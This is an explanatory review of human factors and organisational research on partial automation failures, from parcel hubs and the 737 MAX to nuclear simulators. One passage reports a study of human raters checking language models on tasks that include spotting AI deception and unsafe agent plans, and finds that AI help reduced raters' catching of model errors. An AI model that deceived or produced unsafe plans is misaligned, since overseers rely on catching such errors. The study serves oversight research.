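# Human cooperation with partly failing automation: high-reliability operations and AI-driven logistics

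## What are partial failures and high-reliability organisations?

Automated systems in cockpits, power plants and warehouses often fail in part, when one function stops or goes wrong while the others carry on. People then have to notice the fault, judge how much it affects and keep working with whatever still functions. Two fields study how people do this. Human factors, a branch of psychology and engineering, studies how individuals and crews use machines, largely through experiments. Organisational research has looked at whole workplaces, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, where a badly handled fault can kill many people. Warehouses, freight networks and delivery firms that run on AI face similar faults, usually with less serious consequences.

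In a partial failure, an automated system loses or corrupts some of its functions while the rest keep running. A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than its hazards would suggest. The two subjects are related because people in HROs put much of their effort into finding small faults before these combine into large ones.

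### Four kinds of partial failure

A parcel hub might sort forty thousand parcels a night. Cameras over the conveyor read the labels, a scale in the belt weighs each box, planning software assigns it to a trailer, and a sorter tips it down a chute. About sixty people load the trailers, clear jams and deal with whatever the machines reject.

At midnight one of the cameras loses power. A warning light comes on, the supervisor's screen shows the lane in red, and unread parcels pile up in the reject chute, so everyone can see which function the hub has lost. Staff fetch handheld scanners and sort that lane themselves, and the trailers leave late for a reason everyone understands. This manual sorting is their fallback, the prepared and usually slower way of continuing work when an automated function is unavailable or distrusted.

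A wrong entry in the routing table is a worse problem. Suppose a software update swaps two postcode districts. Every label still scans, every parcel still gets a valid chute, and the hourly count looks normal. This is a silent failure, in which the system gives wrong output without any alarm or other sign. A loader who knows the area may be the first to notice, on seeing coastal addresses go into an inland trailer. If no loader reads the labels, the next person who could notice is a driver at dawn, when several hundred parcels are already on the wrong side of the county.

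Degraded input usually causes a silent failure, so the two categories overlap and look much the same to staff on the floor. Suppose the belt scale drifts and weighs every box a fifth too light. The planning software calculates correctly from these weights and overloads the trailers. Staff see a plan that adds up, though the boxes feel heavier than the screen suggests, and eventually a trailer is found overweight at the weighbridge. They will naturally suspect the planning software, but restarting it won't fix the scale. Separating the two categories is still useful because degraded input has to be repaired upstream of the program whose output looks wrong.

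Suppose a river floods another hub fifty miles north one night. The cameras, scale, software and sorter all work as designed, and every status light is green. But the software keeps building loads for the flooded hub because its designers didn't provide for a hub closing mid-shift. The remedy is an override, a person's decision to depart from what the system recommends, and a loader who has heard about the flood on the radio has the information needed to make it.

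Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, trace such failures to the way designers work. Designers build for the conditions they foresee, which goes well in closed surroundings, where the machine and its environment interact in few and definable ways. Their example is a lift, which has a clear shaft and a fixed number of floors. Street traffic is open, because nobody can list in advance everything that may happen in it. By that measure a sorting hall is fairly closed and a delivery round is open, so unforeseen situations should cause automation more trouble during delivery than during sorting.

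### What should count as an automation failure?

An engineer could fairly object that nothing failed on the night of the flood. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study human performance in nuclear control rooms, address this kind of objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, and that both kinds of definition weaken predictions of how people will cope.

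Under the narrow definition, automation fails only when the supporting system itself breaks down or makes an error. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues applied this definition in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) to an earlier experiment by the same pair, in a dispute over whether a higher degree of automation (how much of a task the system does) makes failures harder to handle. In the experiment, crews in a simulated nuclear plant used a computerised procedure system while a valve failed to close. Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve was part of the plant, and that the automation would have failed only if the procedure system had disappeared or, for example, suggested wrong steps. The narrow definition was reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out what happens when people lose an aid they rely on, but it leaves out too much to serve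 as a general rule.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the software acted when a sensor gave a high angle between wing and airflow, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as the conditions lasted. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines flights that crashed, the sensor gave a false high angle from the start, and the software acted on it as designed. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching that signal would have concluded that the sensor was broken, because the aircraft was accelerating and climbing normally. The same sensor also corrupted the captain's speed and altitude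 readings and set off a stall warning, so the pilots were already busy with several alarms when the nose went down. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist.

A broad definition, by contrast, includes too much. If any behaviour that surprises the user counts as an automation failure, so does a routine pause of the belt that a new loader mistakes for a jam. Two laboratories could both publish on "automation failure" while studying unrelated events.

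Skraaning and Jamieson responded with a taxonomy. Elementary automation failures are losses of function in the automation itself, like the dead camera. Systemic automation failures arise between components or between the automation and its surroundings, and would include both the drifting scale and the flood. Human-automation interaction breakdowns come from how designers have set up the interaction between person and machine, as when the automation enters a mode that the operator has no way to recognise. The taxonomy separates human and organisational slips from the failures that automation induces. The boundaries between categories are imprecise, so the swapped postcodes could count as an elementary failure, as faulty programming, or a systemic one, as a hidden flaw in the logic.

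In one of the fifteen commentaries the journal published, Kanaan and Donmez used the taxonomy to audit research on automated driving. They started from 164 studies and placed 93 failure events in the taxonomy's groups. Skraaning and Jamieson report in their rejoinder that 82 studies had the automation enter an unexpected or hidden mode, and two used a systemic failure. Loft added that participants in experiments, including his own, usually meet a fixed number of failures in random order, so they can learn only how often the system fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability varied with circumstances, and people learned when to step in. This difference seriously limits how well laboratory findings apply to a parcel hub, where staff may discover that the cameras misread wet labels and treat rain as a warning.

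Other commentators disputed the project itself. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke argued that researchers should study how the whole system responds, because most automation sits among several people and several machines. She cites an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which three-member teams took photographs with a simulated drone. In some cases part of a display failed, and in others a teammate posing as an AI system misunderstood requests. When the display failed, the two real participants passed each other the missing information, but when the supposed AI failed, they badgered it, and in many cases gave up and lost the photograph. Some assumed that they themselves must be at fault. People's beliefs about what they were working with changed how they dealt with its errors, and a list of component faults would not include those beliefs.

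Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that the field needs a classification of failures. She worried that, after an accident, the phrase "automation failure" steers investigators towards blaming the technology, while "human performance challenges" steers them towards blaming the operator. Neither phrase does much to help hold to account an organisation that knew of the problem beforehand. She still thought a classification could be useful to people who test systems, provided that one event could carry several labels. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought that human factors specialists should focus on what the interface conveys about the automation's state rather than on defining failures. This includes cases where the automation performs as designed and an accident still follows.

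Skraaning and Jamieson conceded some points to Chiou and reworded parts of the taxonomy. They argued against widening it because experimenters struggle to reproduce a whole organisation even in a high-fidelity simulator, and because a category that includes every bad outcome explains none of them. These arguments are persuasive for people who design experiments, but a shift supervisor needs to know which functions she can no longer rely on, whichever component is to blame. Van Paassen and colleagues similarly argue that, to operators, any loss of support or erroneous behaviour is a failure of the automation. Defining partial failure by lost or corrupted function follows that view and is compatible with Chiou's overlapping labels.

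### The four stages of an automated task

The stage of work at which a function fails also matters. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the imaginary hub, the cameras and the scale gather information. A forecasting program analyses it to estimate how many parcels for each district will have arrived by four in the morning. The planning software chooses an action when it assigns parcels to trailers, and the sorter carries the action out when it tips a box down a chute.

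Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. One hub might use software to forecast volumes but leave the trailer plan to a supervisor. Another might have the software draft the plan for a supervisor to approve, and a third might send the software's plan straight to the sorter. The choice changes what is left for people to do, which is why Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation alters human work rather than simply replacing it. A worker who once read each postcode and threw the parcel into a cage would have noticed the swapped districts within minutes. Her successor watches a screen and clears rejects, so she has no reason to read addresses.

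Errors also pass from one stage to the next. An incorrect weight can lead to a wrong estimate, then an unsafe plan, then an overloaded trailer. A supervisor who draws up the plan has a chance to catch the error before the trailer is loaded, but when software handles all four stages, the first person to encounter the error may be the worker lifting the boxes.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined how faults spread from one part of a system to another, generalising from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He singled out two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expected. It is tightly coupled when its processes run at their own pace, in a fixed order and with little slack (people, time, stock or equipment beyond what normal operation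 needs).

Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even with good managers and trained operators. Because such a system is complex, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody has seen before, and because it is tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, however rarely they happen. The MAX fits this description well, because one sensor fed functions that a pilot would think of as separate, and the crew had very little time to trace their problems to a common source.

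A parcel hub is also complex, but it is more loosely coupled. The belt runs in a fixed order and the trailers have departure times, yet a supervisor can stop the belt and stack boxes on the floor while she works out what went wrong.

The theory is hard to refute, because a plant with a clean record may not have had its accident yet. But it prompted people to examine such records.

### The Berkeley studies and the five principles

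In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to escape Perrow's prediction. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that a series of disasters with organisational causes, including the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, had caught their interest. They chose three operations that could fail terribly but had not: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. At a one-day opening workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*, managers from all three found that they faced the same challenges. The researchers then relied on close case studies because they had no literature on which to base a questionnaire.

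Researchers have found it harder to agree on what qualifies as an HRO. Roberts relies on criteria that Rochlin set out in 1993. An HRO must maintain both safety and a high level of service to keep operating, and it cannot easily trade one for the other. It is also wary of learning by trial and error, because the first error could leave no chance for another trial. A parcel hub does not meet this last criterion, because it can missort a trailer and learn from the mistake.

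The early Berkeley work mostly described the conditions in which these organisations operated. In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld asked what people in them did from moment to moment, and arrived at five principles, which the Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises.

The first principle is preoccupation with failure. People treat any lapse or near miss as evidence about the health of the whole system, and they distrust a long run of success. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, another summary of the principles, describes staff who "assume that each day will be a bad day". The standard example is a sailor who reported that he had lost a tool. His report grounded every aircraft on the carrier, and he received a commendation for it. The 1999 paper also draws on Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their nurses were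 more open about them. A low count of reported errors, which a manager might read as proof of safety, may therefore be a sign of danger.

Reluctance to simplify means considering several explanations and checking a colleague's account even when it sounds right. Roberts describes one such habit, the carriers' "buddy system", in which one crew member carries out a task while a second watches. Sensitivity to operations is the shared effort to maintain situation awareness, or knowledge of the current state of a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Carrier crews communicated using some twenty kinds of device, from radios to sound-powered phones, so that urgent news could be sent in more than one way.

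The other two principles concern what people do once something has gone wrong. Commitment to resilience is the capacity to contain a surprise that nobody prevented. People with relevant knowledge, from any department, gather to work on the problem and disperse when they have dealt with it. The final principle in the paper is underspecification of structures, which Weick and Sutcliffe later gave the clearer name of deference to expertise. Routine decisions follow the hierarchy, but when the tempo rises, they pass to whoever knows most about the matter, regardless of rank.

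Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld meant these habits as a reply to Perrow. People who notice more understand more of the complexity in front of them, and people who feel free to interrupt a process loosen its coupling. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe later urged ordinary businesses to adopt the same habits, but three hazardous workplaces alone cannot support so broad a claim. According to the Field Guide, the reply to Perrow holds only if junior people can speak up and act on what they notice without waiting for permission. In the hub with the swapped postcodes, a loader who thinks the addresses look wrong must be able to stop the belt even when every screen is green.

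## Why do trained operators miss automation errors?

A loader's freedom to stop the belt is useful only if she notices a problem. Since the early 1990s, experimenters have found that people supervising automation often miss its errors, even when they know it can fail and the correct reading is on a display in front of them.

Most of this research concerns two related tendencies. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias means acting on an automated cue, or failing to act for lack of one, instead of weighing the other evidence. Suppose the belt scale at the parcel hub has drifted. A supervisor who has stopped comparing a few trailer weights with the weighbridge each night may be complacent. If the loaders then tell her the boxes feel heavy, and she still sends the trailer out because the screen shows a legal weight, she is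 showing automation bias.

Overtrust, which is trust in a system that exceeds what the system can do, could explain both, but it fits only some of the evidence. In one of the main experiments, people relied heavily on an aid that they believed to be less reliable than it was.

### Complacency under steady automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked forty people to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

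When participants also had to steer and manage fuel, those whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about twenty minutes than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the faults when they looked, but the other tasks competed for their attention, and a routine that behaved the same way throughout gave them little reason to check it.

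The finding is awkward for managers, who usually want automation that performs steadily. It suggests that hub staff may watch their cameras more closely if the cameras fail on wet nights than if they misread a small, constant share of labels every night. But this is a guess based on a short laboratory task, and people in a real hub work with the same equipment for months.

### Errors of omission and commission

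Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots from "glass cockpits", in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated scenarios in which they could make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not announce it. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The researchers attribute both errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly searching for information.

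People may miss events because watching instruments is dull, in which case they would miss the same events without automation. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, tested this with eighty students. Each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to stay on a moving target. They also pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six others. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

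Students who flew with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, compared with 0.18 for students who flew without one. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. In a summary of the work, Skitka attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid, because the events and tasks were identical in both groups.

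The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. They did not overtrust the aid if overtrust means overestimating its reliability, yet they acted as though it needed less checking than their own estimates implied.

People who make commission errors may overlook the contrary evidence, or they may see it and discount it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and suggested how to deal with them. At one point the aid named the wrong fault, and 21% of participants accepted the diagnosis in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who accepted it had not checked all the readings needed to verify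 it, though a minority had. Most commission errors in these experiments therefore involved incomplete checking, which is closely related to complacency.

### Attention, experience and training

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping processes in which attention is central. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything, so she shifts her attention away from whatever seems to be working properly. She then misses failures that trigger no alarm, and follows wrong instructions because she has not seen the readings that contradict them.

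Some errors remain even when people look. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three routes to a commission error. Some participants checked only part of the relevant information, and others saw the contradiction but discounted it. The rest opened the right display but failed to take in what it showed, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". These last participants would appear diligent on camera or in a click log.

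In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reach much the same conclusion about automation bias, adding that training and instructions do not prevent it and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. These findings suggest that hiring good people is unlikely to solve the problem.

Practice does not help operators catch these errors, because each hour with an aid that works also gives them evidence that checking was unnecessary. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct performance. In the earlier life-support experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to accept its diagnosis without checking it. Whether the aid failed during practice may therefore matter more than how long the practice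 lasted.

Experienced people also have cues that novices lack, but they can still ignore them. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the wings or tail. Automated aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was correct. When it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Loaders are in a similar position when boxes feel heavier than the screen shows.

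Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and varied their instructions. Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction can remind a trained person of her training, while a silent failure gives her no such reminder. This suggests that warnings about automation would help a supervisor approving a doubtful trailer plan more than one whose screen looks normal despite swapped postcodes.

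In the same study, crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. This seems to count against the aircraft carriers' buddy system, but the comparison is loose. On a carrier, the second crew member watches a colleague at work. Both members of a simulated crew can rely on the same aid, and a second person who trusts that aid does little to make the check independent.

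### When is it reasonable not to check?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers and accident investigators use the word "complacency". They argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. They point out that checking a reliable system only rarely can be the best use of limited attention. An operator who checks at the best possible rate will still miss faults that occur between checks, so a missed fault alone does not prove complacency.

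Suppose a loader at the parcel hub needs three seconds to read an address, the sorter misroutes one parcel in 2,000 at random, and each misrouted parcel takes up ten minutes of someone's time. Reading 2,000 labels would take her 100 minutes and save ten. She should therefore load the parcels without reading the labels, though she will then miss almost every misrouted one. An investigator tracing a lost parcel back to her could easily call her complacent.

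Occasional sampling is sensible when postcodes are swapped, because the errors arrive in a batch, though reading every label still isn't. If the loader reads one label in a hundred, she spends a minute on 2,000 parcels and has about a 95% chance of reading at least one wrong address by the time 300 misaddressed parcels have passed her. How often she should check depends on how often faults occur, whether they cluster, how much harm they do and what else she has to do.

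Two modelling studies lend the objection some support. The first, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), describes a computer model of the operator built from simple connected units that can learn from experience. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect and the difference between the effects of constant and variable reliability. Ordinary learning could therefore produce the pattern that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed, even without a lax attitude.

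The second, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, addresses the objection more directly. It calculates how an operator in a multi-task flight simulation should ideally divide attention, sets a penalty for departures from that ideal, and applies the model to earlier experimental data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they improved over time. The paper considers this inconsistent with complacency, which should grow as people get used to a system. The result depends on the penalties the modeller chooses, as any such optimum does, but a fair test of complacency requires an ideal against which to compare operators' monitoring.

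To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to measure how often people check, for example by recording where they look or which displays they open, and compare that with a rate set in advance. The rate should reflect how often faults occur, how much harm they do, and what is lost by neglecting other work. Anyone who checks less often than that is complacent, whether or not a fault occurs, and missing a fault is not in itself evidence of complacency. In a simulation by Manzey and colleagues, operators had to click on a reading to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four specific readings were enough to verify most diagnoses, so the researchers could tell who had checked a diagnosis properly, but the study didn't establish how often checking is worthwhile.

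The older experiments only partly support the objection. Students with the aid in Skitka's experiment gave more correct responses than students without it (88.67 against 83.68 out of 100). They got about eleven more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid was silent or wrong. If all errors are equally serious, relying on the aid was worthwhile, and it would stop being so only if errors on those twelve events were roughly twice as serious as the others. In aviation they could be far more serious than that. The students also didn't seem to be saving attention for better uses, since they tracked the target no better than the unaided group and reported just as much effort.

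The constant-reliability condition in the 1993 experiment also included an automated routine that consistently performed poorly. Anyone dividing attention sensibly would have watched that routine closely, so misses by the people using it would be hard to explain as efficient use of attention. Researchers have good evidence that people withdraw attention from automation, but much less on how often they withdraw too much.

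### Supervising a car

Partly automated driving is a useful test because the rules clearly define the driver's job. At level 2 of the industry's scale from 0 to 5, the car controls both steering and speed in some conditions, and the driver must supervise it all the time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, that compared level 2 driving with manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total.

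Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to take up other activities, such as using a phone, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. The combined results therefore do not support the hope that these systems would lighten the driver's work or free attention for spotting hazards. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that gave drivers a side task only in the automated condition, so such tasks do not explain the difference. Individual studies still disagree. In one, drivers took slightly longer glances at the touchscreen but spent no more time in total looking away from the road. A glance away also shows only that the driver could miss a hazard, so the figures are better evidence of exposure to risk than of crashes.

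In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the woman behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the automated system detected Herzberg before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. This was a partial failure, because the car's sensors and tracking worked while its classification failed, and the operator had no useful warning of it.

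The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed faults at Uber as contributing factors, including poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against their automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki's objection does little to excuse the operator, because using a personal phone was not a competing duty. But their concern about blame applies to the company, which had given her the job of watching a system that only occasionally required her to act and had done too little to make sure she could stay attentive.

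### When an imperfect aid makes detection worse

If people check less when they have an aid, an organisation needs to know whether the person and the aid together still catch more faults than the person did alone. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that they generally will. He was responding to researchers who had judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because the models identified fewer than 70% of hazards. He considers the AI's individual score the wrong measure, because a hazard goes undetected only when both the person and the AI miss it.

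In one of his examples, a person catches 80% of faults and an AI catches 60%. If their misses are independent, meaning that the person is just as likely to catch a fault the AI has missed as any other, adding this mediocre AI reduces the share of faults that escape from 20% to 8% (0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08).

Now suppose the person relies on the AI and catches only 30% of the faults that it misses. The AI still misses 40%, and 70% of those get past the person too, so 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. The escape rate is now 28%, which is worse than the 20% that escaped when the person worked alone. The break-even point is 50%, because 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. In general, if the person alone catches a share *h* of faults and the AI catches a share *a*, then the person must catch at least this share of what the AI misses:

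1 − (1 − *h*) / (1 − *a*)

If an AI catches 70% of faults, the same person has to catch a third of the rest to break even. If it catches 80%, the person doesn't have to catch any, because the AI alone matches the person's old record. On this measure, reliance does net harm only when the AI catches fewer faults than the person did alone. Radpour also considers a tired night-shift worker who catches half of all hazards on her own and has an AI that catches 70%. His case is strongest here, because she would be better off with the AI even if she stopped looking altogether.

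Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is one in which people defer uncritically to wrong output, so that their errors coincide with the AI's. But he expects the errors to stay largely independent when the AI only advises or audits. The aid in Skitka's experiment only advised, and students with it noticed about 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. By the formula, students with the aid needed to notice about 50% of those events to break even, so they were still slightly ahead, assuming that they noticed every event the aid did announce and that the unaided students would have noticed 97% of all 100 events. That small advantage leaves out the aid's wrong recommendations, most of which the students followed. The formula covers only missed faults, so it overstates the benefit of any aid that also gives bad instructions.

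### People checking language models

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured something close to how often people are right when the AI is wrong, which is the critical quantity in this calculation. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by an AI and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they took the most common answer among three raters. Some raters worked alone and others had help from a language model.

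Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of questions, and Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the unaided raters were right only 36.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, that figure would have been about 62.5%. People and models tend to find the same questions hard, so their errors overlapped even when the raters could not rely on the AI.

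The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, and the rater picked the final answer. Raters' accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong dropped from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Raters' accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong dropped from 36.2% to 21.8%. Their overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, because they did better on questions that the model answered correctly. With Sonnet's help, raters caught about seven of its mistakes in every hundred questions, down from about thirteen. An employer who uses people to catch the model's mistakes would miss that drop by looking only at overall accuracy.

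Raters with AI help were also less accurate on unsafe plans for AI agents, where a miss matters most. Raters without help judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's.

Moray and Inagaki's defence is weaker here than in a cockpit, because a model that is wrong on a third of questions should be checked often. But the raters may not have known the error rate, and Shi and colleagues had chosen questions that models often get wrong. They also describe their comparison as observational, so it does not establish that the help caused the drop. The raters came from an online pool of people who do AI-related tasks. Trained specialists might do better, but the research on pilots gives little reason to expect it.

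Inattention may not be the whole explanation either. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was correct, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the correct answer on a set of questions about deception, and 16% did on a set about values. Random choice from three answers would have done better. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden the model's confidence, so the raters were not simply taking the top item. They apparently found the wrong answers convincing, perhaps for the same reasons the model produced them.

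Gemini was supposed to keep raters involved by leaving them the parts it was unsure about. On a set of questions about culture, it filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. The raters mostly reviewed finished work, much as the hub's supervisor does when she approves a trailer plan.

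## Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

People who only review finished work have less to do than people who produce part of it, but they may be less ready to take over when the machine stops. Human factors researchers call the general idea the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. The idea is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but people perform worse when it fails.

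Suppose two parcel hubs use the same planning software. At one, the software only forecasts volumes, and the supervisor draws up the trailer plan herself. At the other, which is more automated, the software also makes the plan and sends it straight to the sorter. If the software crashes at both hubs during a night shift, both supervisors have to plan the rest of the night by hand, but the one at the more automated hub will probably do worse. She is out of the loop, meaning that she has lost situation awareness or practice because automation has been doing the task. She doesn't know which trailers are nearly full or why the software was holding one back.

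Automation may still be worthwhile even if it makes failures harder to handle, because failures may be rare. If a more automated hub saves half an hour on every normal night but loses five extra hours whenever the software crashes, it still saves time overall if crashes happen on fewer than one night in eleven. To make that calculation, a designer needs to know whether the extra loss is real and how it grows as the software takes on more of the work.

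### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if it did more of the work within a stage of the task, extended to a later stage, or both. They ranked manual work 0, the least automated system 1, and so on.

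They then ranked how well people did under each degree of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so two conditions received different ranks only if they differed statistically significantly at the 5% level, and tied otherwise.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two such rankings agree. It is 1 when they are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are in opposite orders. If an experiment compared three degrees of automation and people did significantly better only with the highest, tau would be about 0.82. The researchers calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results.

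| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance on return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the cost. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the critical values they list correspond to a 10% significance level. The result for routine performance would be significant under almost any test. The results for return to manual work and situation awareness are significant at about the usual 5% level, but neither would be significant in a two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction. The workload result is weaker than it looks, because its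 printed test statistic implies a p-value of about .11.

Tau also measures only how consistently the rankings agree, so a value of −.337 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The designer weighing half an hour a night against five hours after a crash can't get either number from tau. Five of the nine experiments on return to manual work had a negative tau, and the values for the other four ranged from zero to .33.

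In those nine experiments, "failure" meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand. This is much closer to the crash at two in the morning than to a silent failure such as the swapped postcodes. The researchers counted errors of omission and commission only as signs of poor situation awareness. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about silent failures, apart from one of its weaker results.

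### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and her colleagues also asked whether some increases in automation do more harm than others. They looked at six experiments in which the lower degree of automation helped people gather and analyse information and the higher degree chose actions for them. In these, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual work, so both the benefit and the harm were more consistent than in the full set.

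Their explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to keep track of the situation. A supervisor who decides which trailer to fill next has to know how full the others are. Once software makes that choice, she can finish her night shift without knowing. The researchers concluded that no middle level of automation provides the benefits without the risks. They advised that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual work is a serious concern.

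The advice is sensible, but the −.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments had a score for return to manual work, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both. The boundary is a promising hypothesis supported by one research group's experiments.

### Nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator

Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else. One of the four tested military personnel working outside their speciality. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured return to manual work, and its tau was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning saw little in these four experiments to support predictions about complex workplaces.

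*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a simulator of a whole plant. Eight crews of three followed operating procedures, once by hand and three times with a computerised procedure system that did progressively more of the work.

Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then activated the relief system, and later the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant.

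Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant difference in response time, task performance or workload between crews handling the stuck valve with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness, by their measure, improved as the degree of automation rose. If the lumberjack effect had held, crews with more automation should have handled the failure worse.

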